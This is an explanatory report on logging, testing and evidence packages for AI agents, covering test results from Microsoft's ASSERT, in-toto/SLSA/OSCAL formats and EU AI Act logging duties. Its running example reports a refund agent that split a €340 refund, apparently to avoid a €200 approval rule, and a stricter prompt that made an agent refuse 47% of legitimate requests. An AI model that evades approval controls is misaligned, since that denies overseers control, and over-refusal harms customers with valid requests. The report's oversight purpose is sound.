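Problems in the test environment can also contribute to failures. In the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, so labeling all of them `error` would have been too generous to the agents. Someone has to read the traces to decide which tasks should get that label.

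### Microsoft's bank-support test

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* gives an example of what such tests can find in a bank's customer support agent. ASSERT takes a requirement in plain language, generates test conversations from it, runs the agent, and has a judge score the traces. The requirement here was that anyone asking about a client in a sensitive risk category needs verified authorization first. The agent had a correct check for deposit accounts, but the bank's loan, brokerage and client-record services, which were added later, never called it.

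Microsoft compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts, which it froze beforehand so that no version got an easier test. The measure was how often the agent did something the requirement forbids:

| Version | Reported rate | Matching count out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 6 |
| Stricter prompt | 6% | 4 |
| Rule enforced outside the model | 0% | 0 |

Microsoft published only percentages, so the counts are inferred. If only half of the prompts tested forbidden behavior, three and two violations out of 36 would fit the percentages equally well.

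Taking 72 as the denominator, the stricter prompt prevented a net two violations, which could easily be luck. The external rule removed all six. If the rule had no effect and each changed case were as likely to get worse as better, the chance of all six improving would be 1 in 64. That is decent evidence that the rule works, and so is its design, because it is ordinary code that blocks the data whatever the model writes.

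Zero violations in 72 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of seeing no violations in 72 independent cases would be 0.96⁷², or about 5%. With 36 relevant cases, the limit would be about 8%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one program generated all the prompts from one requirement, and similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Microsoft also ran 72 longer conversations and sensibly kept them separate, since a combined total of 144 would mix two kinds of test.

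When a record has no risk category, the published rule assumes `standard` and lets the data through. A new service that left out the field would bypass the rule, much as the loan service bypassed the original check. More prompts of the same kind might never reveal this gap, but a test case with the field missing would.

Judge errors also matter with only 72 cases. If the judge disagreed with people on 10% of them, that would be about seven cases, which is more than the original agent's total violations. Software can answer some questions directly from the trace, such as whether authorization came before the data, by checking the order of the calls. Assay's makers use only this kind of check in their own metrics and report 100% consistency, against 85–95% for judges. That consistency applies only to checking a recorded run, not to what the agent will do next time.

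A second comparison, on 120 new cases, involved customers who claimed authority they didn't have. No field in the request showed that the claim was false, so Microsoft used a classifier, a model that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable. Both the classifier and a stricter prompt reduced the forbidden behavior to 0%. But the agent with the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of the legitimate requests, compared with 27% for the classifier and for the original agent. Both approaches would have passed every test in a file containing only forbidden requests, and so would an agent that refuses everybody. The shop's file includes `pays_90_without_approval` for this reason.

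### What a passing file proves

A JUnit file without failures, errors or skips shows that one version of the agent received no failing score from one scorer on the listed cases. If the shop changes the model, the instructions or the scorer, it has to run the tests again. The version properties in the sample record what the shop tested, but they are only text that a person or program entered, so the shop needs hashes to tie them to the real files.

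The file also can't show which cases are missing. If a developer deletes `does_not_split_340`, one of five cases, the report shows four cases and no failures. The reviewer should compare the list of cases with the previous release's list, ask about any that are gone, and check that the number of tests isn't zero.

A new file can contain old results because Waza can reuse stored results to save time. It discards them when the test settings, tasks or input files change, but the skill being tested isn't on that list. Waza turns off reuse for graders whose scores can vary, such as judges, but the agent's output can vary even when the grader is consistent. The shop should switch off stored results for a release test.

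The test cases come from people's or models' guesses about what customers will write. ASSERT's *Concepts* advises treating a single run as a reason to investigate and says that the framework isn't a compliance or certification tool. It also warns that tests can trigger real actions if the agent is connected to live systems. For example, a test of the €340 refund will pay out the money if it runs against the real payment company.

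## How are these files tied together into an evidence package?

The shop tested version 3.4.1 of its agent on August 28, and one of the five cases failed because the agent split the €340 refund in one trial out of twenty. The decision record of September 3 shows the same version paying real customers. Somebody must have released the agent despite the failure, but neither file contains that person's name or reasons.

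A receipt covers one action, a SARIF file covers a tool's findings, and a JUnit file covers test results. A reviewer also needs to know which release each file concerns, which requirement it supports, and who accepted the remaining risk. An evidence package is the set of records, findings, test results and approvals for one release or period, and the links that provide this information.

### The links

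Most of the links are hashes. The shop should hash these things and put the results in every file that depends on them:

- the agent's configuration, meaning its code, instructions and tool definitions
- the rules, using the policy digest
- the test set, so that deleting `does_not_split_340` changes the hash
- the trace of each test or conversation that a finding refers to

If the shop rents its model, it can't hash the model. It can only record the name the provider gives the model, so a change the provider makes under the same name won't show up in the record.

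The sample files are missing a link. The September decision record and the August JUnit file both contain the policy digest `c07d...`, so the tests used the rules that applied to the refund. But only the decision record has a hash of the configuration, so the reviewer couldn't tell if a developer had edited the agent's instructions on September 1 without changing the version number.

Identifiers have to match too. Each test run needs its own number, as each conversation already has. The sample files use two names for the €200 rule, `refunds-above-200` in the decision record and `REFUND-200` in the SARIF file. A person will guess that these are the same rule, but a program needs a list that maps one name to the other.

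Finally, someone has to sign a statement that lists every file with its hash. Otherwise the shop could pair August's scan with July's better test results, and each file would still look genuine. The signature prevents anyone else from swapping files later, but the signer can still run the tests three times and list only the best run. Numbering the test runs in order makes this easier to notice.

### Assay's summary file

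Assay, the tool for checking recorded runs, writes a file called `summary.json` next to its JUnit and SARIF files. It has a `provenance` section for links of this kind:

| Field | What it identifies | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `assay_version` | The version of Assay | Yes |
| `verify_mode` | Whether signature checking was on | Yes |
| `policy_pack_digest` | The rules | No |
| `baseline_digest` | The earlier results used for comparison | No |
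| `trace_digest` | The recorded run | No |
| `bundle_digest` | The archive that Assay replayed | No |
| `source_run_id` | The original run behind a replay | No |

The draft specification's minimal example reports ten passed tests and fills in only the two required fields. Such a file is valid, but a reviewer can't tell from it which rules or agent the tests covered. The specification makes the trace digest optional for reasons of privacy and size, but size is a weak reason because a SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters.

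A reviewer should look at `verify_mode` first, because "disabled" means someone turned off signature checking. Assay can also replay its checks from a saved archive. The specification recommends marking the results as a replay but doesn't require it, so unmarked results may still come from a replay.

Even a complete `provenance` section has no field for the agent's release, the requirement or an accepted risk. It also doesn't include hashes of the JUnit and SARIF files, so the three files are connected mainly by being in the same folder. The shop could add its own fields, since programs that read the file must ignore any they don't recognize, but other tools would ignore them too.

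Assay can also export a separate evidence bundle and check it offline. The bundle is an archive whose contents have identifiers computed from the data. Assay uses it to generate a "trust card", a readable page that lists the claims the evidence supports and a fixed set of things the tool doesn't try to show.

### in-toto and SLSA

Software developers already have a general format for linking a claim to a file. in-toto is an open-source project for recording how people and programs produce software. A statement in in-toto's *Statement layer specification* has four parts:

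- `_type` gives the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the files that the claim concerns, each with its hash.
- `predicateType` names the kind of claim.
- `predicate` contains the claim itself.

An outer envelope holds the signature. Software that checks a statement matches the subject by hash alone, so renaming a file does no harm.

in-toto has a predicate for test results, with an overall result, the configuration, and lists of passed, warned and failed tests. The shop could make its release the subject and put the hash of the test set in the configuration. But the email test with the unavailable judge and the skipped card test don't fit any of the three lists, so the package still needs the JUnit file.

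SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses in-toto statements to describe builds. In SLSA, provenance is a claim that a builder, usually an automated service, produced certain files by running a certain process on certain inputs. The idea is to examine a few build platforms thoroughly and then let software check everything they sign. In the shop's case, provenance would show that the harness in production came from the code the scanner checked before release.

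SLSA doesn't assess code quality. TODO Group (2026), an association of companies' open-source offices, says these formats may not capture which model or agent took part, what instructions it had, how closely a person reviewed the work, or who was responsible. Participants in a working session of the group discussed an "AI bill of materials" that would record this information alongside the existing formats.

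### Does a format for software builds fit a refund?

Microsoft's toolkit can convert its receipts into SLSA provenance. With the long type identifiers shortened, the refund would look like this:

```json
{"_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
 "subject": [{"name": "pkg:agentmesh/tool/issue_refund",
              "digest": {"sha256": "..."}}],
 "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
 "predicate": {"buildDefinition": {
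   "buildType": "mcp-tool-call v1",
   "externalParameters": {
     "agent_did": "did:mesh:support-agent",
     "cedar_policy_id": "policy:refunds:v1",
     "cedar_decision": "allow"}}}}
```

This format lets a company reuse software it already has for checking signatures and storing attestations. But it fits the refund badly, because the statement, read literally, means that a build produced the tool `issue_refund`, which existed long before the customer complained. A refused call fits even worse, because it produces nothing. Microsoft's tutorial doesn't explain whether the hash covers the tool, the call or the result.

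The decision is also an odd fit for `externalParameters`, which in SLSA is for inputs from outside the build platform, because "allow" is the gateway's own conclusion. Microsoft's example also leaves out a second section, `runDetails`, which SLSA requires even at the lowest build level, so a strict checker may reject the file.

The general in-toto statement is more flexible because anyone can define a new kind of predicate. However, in-toto describes its framework as a way to make claims about how software is produced, and its subjects are software files. A refund has no such file, but the shop could hash the payment company's signed response or the execution record and use that as the subject. The shop should reserve SLSA provenance for the harness.

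Another SLSA format, the verification summary, suits a whole package better. In it, the checker signs its own identity, the time, the hash of the policy it applied, the hashes of the attestations it examined, and a result of `PASSED` or `FAILED`. The shop's auditor could sign something similar, but would need a third result for a release that failed a test and went live with a manager's permission.

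In a SLSA draft on software dependencies, each event gets its own attestation, and the inventory for a release refers to these attestations without merging them. The shop can do the same with its conversations by listing their checkpoints in the package and leaving customers' messages in the restricted store.

### Linking coding sessions to the code

A coding agent may have written part of the shop's harness. The commit usually shows what changed and which account made the change, but not which model wrote it or what the agent had read. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that fills this gap. Both work at JFrog, whose Artifactory product Gradle, a maker of build software, offers as a place to store attestations. Their design works as follows:

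1. Software attached to the harness records each coding session, including prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. The agent has no access to the log store or the signing key.
2. When someone commits the code, the software signs an in-toto statement with the commit as its subject. The statement gives the address and hash of each session log and names the harness, an accountable owner and, optionally, the models, the tools and any reviewers.
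3. A registry stores the logs and the statement.
4. Before the code is merged or deployed, a gate checks the signature, the hashes and the organization's rules. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the change.

In the last step, the gate has to report a failure when it finds no statement, because GitHub counts a skipped required check as passed.

The shop can also follow the links in reverse. If it learns that a tool server was compromised in August, it can search the logs for sessions that used the server and find the commits those sessions affected.

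A gate can detect a missing statement, but it may not detect a session missing from a statement. If three sessions contributed to a commit and the recorder captured only two, the statement lists two and looks complete. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact. In their main example, the only person in the `reviewers` field is the developer who owns the change. That would satisfy a rule that merely requires a named reviewer, so the rule should require someone other than the owner.

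One of their examples resembles the shop's case. A support agent refuses a refund on a 20-day-old order because the policy allows 14 days. There is no commit, so the subject of the statement is the session log. The result field contains `COMPLETED`, which means the case ended. The refusal appears only in a written summary, so software that reads the result field can't tell a refund from a refusal. The accountable owner is a team's shared email address, which doesn't identify a person.

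Kainan and Hershman describe the design but don't report any use of it, and their sample files don't come from a real deployment. The design seems a sensible way to find the evidence behind a change in a coding session, but for refunds it would add little to a decision record and an execution record.

### OSCAL and the link to requirements

An auditor often starts from a requirement and looks for the evidence that the company meets it. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language, or OSCAL, is a format from NIST for this direction of work. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, describe six kinds of OSCAL document:

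| Document | What it contains | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of controls | All the shop's payment rules |
| Profile | The controls for one setting | The rules for refunds by agents |
| Component definition | How a system implements a control | The gateway holds refunds above €200 |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when, and by which criteria | Twenty trials per case before release |
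| Assessment results | The outcome for each control | Satisfied or not satisfied |
| Plan of action and milestones | Repairs for failed controls | Prevent split refunds by September 30 |

FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, requires OSCAL. The paper adds 16 properties to make it usable for AI. Some turn a control into a calculation by naming a measure, a comparison and a threshold. Others set when the check runs and whether a failure is logged, triggers a warning or blocks the system. Four link the control to a policy, an objective, a risk and its treatment. The last three record why the threshold is defensible, how much remaining risk is acceptable, and whom the organization consulted.

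Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested this on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 loan records. Their software checked the data and the model's predictions against five controls and wrote the results in OSCAL. Four controls passed, but the fifth, which compared outcomes between age groups, produced a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. The software therefore created a risk entry and an open repair item. If the control had been set to block, training would have stopped. The researchers then corrected for gender, which reduced the model's gender gap to 0.012 with 79.5% accuracy, but they left the age problem for later.

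The paper's inconsistent numbers show a weakness of machine-readable verdicts. Its results table gives the gender ratio in the data as 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.80, but the ratio calculated in the text from the rates for women and men is 0.787, which fails. The software validated its output against NIST's schema, but schema validation can only detect missing or badly formed fields, not a wrong ratio.

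The other test used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results across age and gender groups, but the paper doesn't report the scores. This shows that the format can hold results from two different kinds of model. The paper leaves language models for future work, and neither test assessed an agent. The lead author founded Venturalítica, the company that maintains the software, and would benefit if others adopted the approach.

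The shop could write its €200 rule as an OSCAL control with a threshold of zero unapproved refunds. Each control comes out as either satisfied or not satisfied. The 600 large refunds whose log had no approval field fit neither result, so the shop would have to explain them separately. The paper's property for acceptable risk holds a criterion, such as a minimum ratio, so the shop still needs to record who accepted the failed test.

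### Approvals, waivers and version changes

Ojewale and colleagues put such decisions in the same chronological trail as technical events. They define three kinds: an `Approval` permits something, such as a release; a `RiskWaiver` permits an exception to a normal control, under conditions or for a limited time; and an `Attestation` states that something is true, for example that the tests were complete. Each includes the person responsible, the reasons, the systems it applies to, and references to supporting documents.

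The decision missing from the shop's files might look like this, with some fields left out:

```json
{"event_type": "RiskWaiver",
 "timestamp": "2026-08-31T16:20:00Z",
 "actor": "head-of-support",
 "deployment_id": "support-agent-3.4.1",
 "details": {
   "rationale": "Agent split a refund in 1 of 20 trials; fix due in 3.5",
   "constraints": "Finance checks daily for repeat refunds. Ends 2026-09-30.",
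   "references": ["eval-0828/does_not_split_340"]}}
```

A reviewer who finds two €170 refunds on September 12 can now ask whether the finance department did its daily check. If the refunds were instead made on October 2, the waiver had expired and the agent should no longer have been running without a fix.

Version changes belong in the same trail. Suppose someone edits the agent's instructions on September 10. Ojewale and colleagues would record the edit as a configuration change, along with when it happened and who made it. The reviewer can then see that the August tests don't cover conversations after that date. Software can also enforce the order of events, for example by requiring an approval before any deployment.

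They built a small Python library to show that this is practical. Compliance staff can enter approvals and waivers with a simple command, and the library adds them to the same hash chain as the technical events. They haven't yet studied how auditors use the result.

They write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut it short, but this check requires a checkpoint stored elsewhere. They also propose exporting selected events with their hash links. If the shop exports only events 5, 9 and 14, the reviewer can check each event's own hash but not the connection between them, because event 9 links to event 8, which the reviewer doesn't have. The shop should export an unbroken stretch of the trail or sign each event separately.

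### Which format answers which question

| Format | Question it answers | Main reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley's decision receipt | Did the rules allow this action? | Auditor, business partner | Whether the action ran |
| Execution receipt | Did the action run, and with what result? | Auditor, finance staff | Whether anyone permitted it |
| SARIF | What problems did a tool find? | Developer | Who accepted them, and when |
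| JUnit XML | Which tests passed? | Release manager | Deleted cases; a standard place for repeat trials |
| Assay's `summary.json` | How did a checking run end? | Build system | The release, the requirement, accepted risks |
| in-toto statement | Which file does this claim concern? | Checking software | Whether the claim is true |
| SLSA provenance | Which build produced this software? | Deployment gate | What the software did afterward |
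| Agentic Process Evidence | Which sessions led to this commit or case? | Security team | Sessions that the recorder missed |
| OSCAL assessment results | Did the system meet each control? | Compliance officer | A result for "can't be decided" |
| Ojewale and colleagues' trail | Who approved or changed what? | Internal auditor | Whether a change caused the harm |

A small company doesn't need all ten. The shop could use its own records, one SARIF file for the code, another for September's conversations, the JUnit file, the approvals and waivers, and a manifest that lists them. OSCAL is worth using when a customer or regulator asks for it, or when the same evidence must meet several sets of requirements.

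### A manifest for the refund agent

The manifest below covers September. It doesn't follow a standard format, and its hashes are invented and shortened. The shop could make it the predicate of an in-toto statement, with the release as the subject and the signature in the envelope.

```json
{
  "package": "refund-agent-2026-09",
  "release": {
    "agent_version": "3.4.1",
    "commit": "4f7a...",
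    "config_hash": "sha256:5e0b...",
    "model": "example-model-2026-08",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:c07d..."
  },
  "requirement": {
    "control": "Approval of large refunds",
    "rule_names": ["refunds-above-200", "REFUND-200"]
  },
  "before_release": {
    "test_runs": ["eval-0828"],
    "test_set": "sha256:77b2...",
    "junit": "sha256:84af...",
    "code_findings_sarif": "sha256:1d6c...",
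    "build_provenance": "sha256:a05e..."
  },
  "decisions": {
    "approval": "sha256:e913...",
    "waivers": [{"covers": "does_not_split_340",
                 "accepted_by": "head-of-support",
                 "ends": "2026-09-30",
                 "record": "sha256:3c48..."}]
  },
  "in_operation": {
    "from": "2026-09-01",
    "to": "2026-09-30",
    "configuration_changes": 0,
    "checkpoints": "sha256:b6d1...",
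    "trail_findings_sarif": "sha256:09fe...",
    "refunds_on_payment_company_list": 2140,
    "refunds_in_trail": 2139
  },
  "open_items": [
    "One refund on the payment company's list has no record",
    "Email test had no complete verdict",
    "Refunds to the original card were not tested"
  ],
  "prepared_by": "compliance-4"
}
```

A reviewer who asks about the €340 refund starts with the decision record and finds the configuration hash, `5e0b...`, under `release`. If the shop took that hash from the version it tested, the August results apply to the agent that paid the refund. The waiver records who accepted the failed test. The checkpoint file has an entry for `run-7731`, so the reviewer knows to expect three receipts.

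The individual files carry the release and run identifiers. They can't contain the manifest's hash, because the shop computes it after the files are finished. The shop should send that hash to its auditor as soon as someone signs the manifest. Otherwise, the shop could later replace the whole package with one that makes it look better.

The shop has the most reason to shorten the list of open items, but the auditor can rebuild most of it independently. The JUnit file contains the errors and skipped cases, and the auditor can find the missing refund by comparing the trail with a list obtained directly from the payment company.

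## What do laws and standards require of agent logs?

Few laws mention anything like the signed receipts and manifest in the shop's September package. The best-known legal duty to log AI systems, in the EU's AI Act, doesn't apply until December 2027 and probably won't cover a refund agent even then. Older rules for brokers, hospitals and banks already apply when those organizations use agents, and some are stricter about protecting records.

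### Which agents the EU AI Act will cover

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. The logging duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes scoring credit applications, filtering résumés and deciding who gets public benefits.

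Refunding lost parcels isn't on that list, but developers can easily think it is. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by a developer of receipt software, has a section headed "Your agent is probably high-risk". That is a fair warning for someone building a lender's agent, but it is wrong for many agents that answer customers or write code.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the purpose for which its maker offers it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent doing it, such as ranking job applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats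 human oversight as a duty that high-risk systems must meet, so having it doesn't take an agent out of the category. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the Act means.

Suppose the shop buys a second agent to filter applications for warehouse jobs. That agent is high-risk. The company that sells it is the **provider**, and the shop, which uses it, is the **deployer**. If the shop instead uses its own support agent to filter applicants, it changes the agent's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Those duties don't pass to the company that supplies the underlying language model. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that a model provider's compliance work doesn't cover an agent another company builds on the model.

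### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than two weeks before that date:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components and regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

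The regulation's stated reasons for the change include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Help Net Security article predates the change and gives August 2026 as the enforcement date, so anyone using it as a checklist will need to correct the date.

Systems on the market before a cut-off date get a grace period, which ends for a type of system when its design changes significantly. The seller of a hiring agent therefore has a reason to record changes to the model, instructions and tools well before any logging duty applies. Without those records, the seller would struggle to show that the design had stayed the same. There will probably be disputes over whether replacing the language model in an otherwise unchanged agent counts as a significant change.

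### What the four articles on logs require

| Article | Who must act | What is required | What a record or test file could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | A JUnit case that makes the agent act and fails if no record appears |
| 13 | Provider | Where relevant, the instructions explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Sample records with a known correct reading |
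| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Old receipts that match a checkpoint stored at the time |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months; monitor the system; report risks and serious incidents | The same, plus findings from regular checks of the trail |

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page is short. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes. In the case of the hiring agent, they would work like this:

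- **Spotting risks and substantial modifications.** The logs should help someone notice that the agent has begun rejecting qualified applicants, or that its behavior has changed in a way the original safety assessment didn't plan for.
- **Monitoring by the provider after sale.** The seller might compare rejection rates across all its customers.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** The shop's HR manager might notice that the agent rejects everyone with a gap in their career.

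Article 12 lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. No such list exists for a hiring agent, so its maker has to work out the fields from the three purposes. The Act doesn't require a hiring agent's log to name the person who approved a decision, though that field is an obvious one to include.

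The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe the mechanisms that let a deployer use the logs properly. A deployer who keeps every log for years can still misread them if they don't know what an empty approval field means.

The six-month period is a minimum. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* both require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, unless other laws, privacy law in particular, provide otherwise. If the shop's agent rejects an applicant on January 10, 2028, and the shop deletes the log after six months, the log will be gone if the applicant files a discrimination complaint in August. The shop should check how long applicants have to complain before deciding how long to keep its logs. Financial institutions instead keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

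Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If the seller hosts the hiring agent, most of the logs may be on the seller's servers, and the shop should secure access to them by contract. The copies a model provider keeps to detect abuse would not be enough, because the provider deletes them after 30 days, five months too early.

Deployers also have to show that their retention rules cover the AI system in question. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers a specific AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A simple test is to time how long a colleague takes to find a specific decision from five months ago.

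### Does the Act require signed logs?

Article 12 does not mention signatures, hashes, chains or a file format, though sellers of receipt software often suggest that it requires them. The Help Net Security article concedes this, but argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone can alter them without detection. It also argues that any design with an outside key, a receipt for each action and a verifiable chain will satisfy the aim of Article 12.

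The first part of that argument is reasonable but overstated. A regulator has reason to doubt a log that the company under investigation could have edited. But investigators routinely work with imperfect records by checking them against others, and locked storage can also make an unsigned log believable.

An unbroken chain of signed receipts can still omit information that Article 12 requires. Farley's decision receipt has no field for the model, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the receipts when a provider had replaced one model with another, a change that might count as a substantial modification. A well-designed unsigned log with the model's version in every record would be more useful for identifying such changes.

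Vendors would have a stronger case under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. If an attacker can break into a hiring agent and erase the evidence, its maker may have trouble showing that its security is appropriate. Even so, the maker could protect the logs with access controls or storage that nobody can overwrite.

Asqav, the developer's project, is also the company behind Gomes Marques's receipt drafts, which map receipts to provisions of EU law. Such a mapping can help an auditor find the right field quickly, but it has no legal force. Article 12 doesn't list fields for most systems, so the mapping depends on its author's reading of the three purposes.

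*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* points out that current logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor handovers or oversight that doesn't happen in practice. It concludes that such logs don't meet Article 12 in high-risk work shared between people and AI. That reading is contestable because Article 12 leaves open which events to log, but it is still useful to record what people do as well as what the agent does. If a manager confirms 200 rejections in ten minutes, a log of the agent's own steps will look fine, and only the confirmation times will show that nobody read the applications.

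*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) claims that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This might take an afternoon for the refund agent, which has only three tools. It would take far longer for an agent with a web browser and a company-wide login, and the provider may be unable to tell when the inventory is complete.

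### The draft standards on AI logging

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal as a **harmonised standard**, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their systems meet the requirements.

Work on these standards is late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Two of those concern logging:

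| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, as part of a series on trustworthy AI | Sent to national standards bodies for comment on May 28, 2026; not harmonised |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Events that AI systems should be able to log, with requirements and an information model | European comment stage began in November 2025; European publication listed for June 2027 |

The first draft covered both logging and human oversight, according to the Help Net Security article. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version the European standards committee sent out in May, covers only logging. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists transparency and human oversight as separate second and third parts. A company working from an older copy may have the wrong document.

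ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute, dates the international text 2026 and calls the European version a final draft. But if the European version is published in June 2027, the date given in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), makers of hiring agents will have less than six months before their duties begin. It makes sense for them to start earlier, because the fields needed for the €200 rule (who acted, on what, under which rule, with whose approval and with what result) are likely to be useful under any final text, and a company can rename them later.

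Until one of these standards is final and harmonised, no vendor can truthfully sell a log format as presumed to comply with Article 12.

### Rules that already apply: brokers, hospitals and banks

Older record-keeping rules also apply to agents. A brokerage that lets an agent write to clients, for example, must keep those messages as it would an employee's.

**US brokers.** SEC Rule 17a-4, from the US securities regulator, requires firms that trade securities to preserve listed types of record, many of them for three or six years. Firms once had to keep electronic records in write-once storage, where nobody could rewrite or erase them. Since 2023 they have been allowed to use what the rule calls an audit trail instead. The system must record every change and deletion, with the date, the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and must allow the original to be re-created.

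Here, "audit trail" means the editing history of a stored record, which is narrower than its meaning for agents. A firm could have a flawless editing history for a message without recording why an agent sent it. A hash chain alone doesn't satisfy the rule, because it can reveal that someone changed "sell" to "buy" in a stored order but can't restore the original word, so the firm has to keep the earlier version. The rule doesn't require signed receipts, though they could help show that the recovered version is the right one.

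**US health records.** The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. They must also review those records regularly and give each user a unique identifier. Each organization decides which events to log and in what format. They must keep compliance documents for six years, but it's unclear whether this applies to every line of an access log, so many organizations keep their logs for six years to be safe.

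If an agent opens patient files under a shared software account, the log may identify the reader of 400 files only as "integration-service", without recording which doctor's request led to each one. A receipt with the agent's identity and the chain of authority would supply the missing information, as long as it doesn't expose the patient number through a plain hash.

**EU finance.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers, payment firms and others since January 2025. Its detailed rules require them to decide which events to log and how long to keep the logs, synchronize clocks, detect failures of the logging system, and protect the logs against tampering and deletion. So DORA requires the protection that vendors read into the AI Act, but like that Act, it doesn't specify a method. The shop isn't a financial firm, but its payment company probably is,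 which is another reason to trust the company's list of refunds over the shop's own.

A bank could use a JUnit XML test file, but not a receipt, to help show under DORA that it detects failures of its logging system. The bank could stop the recorder in a test environment and report in the file whether an alarm went off.

### How quickly must the records be usable?

A record that takes a week to find may be fine for an annual audit but useless for an incident report. The deadlines vary a great deal:

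| Rule | Who reports | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| GDPR | Any organization with a reportable leak of personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
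| EU AI Act, Article 26, from December 2027 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Immediately, to the provider first |

The two state laws cover critical safety incidents at the companies that build the most powerful models, and an unapproved refund isn't such an incident. For the shop, the GDPR deadline is the most likely to matter, for instance if `send_email` sends one customer's order history to another.

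None of these laws sets a search speed for logs, but their deadlines limit how long a search can take. At ten seconds per record, one person would need about 49 hours of continuous reading to review the roughly 17,600 actions of the Hugging Face intrusion. That is a little over six working days, which fits a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one, unless several people share the work or software can pick out the relevant records. The slowest kinds of cloud archive take 12 to 48 hours to return a file, so recent records shouldn't be stored there.

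Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI now store their own data, so the developer may not have the records. If an incident is discovered in a customer's account, the developer's 72-hour report may depend on how quickly that customer can search its logs, and contracts should cover this. A first report needs the time, the systems affected and what the agent did. Checking every signature can wait until the final report, as long as somebody makes a protected copy of the records before the clean-up begins.

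### What the voluntary schemes ask for

Several organizations have published guidance specifically for agents. None of it is law, though a customer can make any of it binding by writing it into a contract.

| Scheme | Status | What it asks for | What a receipt or test file could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Required for anyone who wants its certificate | Logs of the system's processes, actions and outputs, where permitted, to support investigations | Sample receipts; results of adversarial tests |
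| AARM | Required for a product that claims to conform | A tamper-evident receipt for each action, with its context, the decision and the outcome | A decision receipt linked to an execution receipt |
| OWASP's MCP list | Recommended | Detailed logs of tool calls and changes of context, kept in an unalterable audit trail | Whether every test call to a server left a record |
| NIST's work on agents | In preparation | Public input on identity, authorization and logging for agents | Nothing yet, since there is no agent-specific requirement to meet |

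AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents. An insurer has an interest in finding out what went wrong, so the standard's logging requirement probably serves a practical purpose. But the requirement is broad, and a log with no field for the approver could plausibly pass. The company revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which version a certificate refers to.

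The Cloud Security Alliance's Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) comes closest to describing the receipts that vendors sell. It describes software that intercepts an agent's action, checks it against policy and the session so far, and then writes a receipt. The shop's pair, `dec-0412` and `exe-0413`, matches this much more closely than a decision receipt alone. However, AARM is a specification for products, and a conforming product can still enforce a badly written rule.

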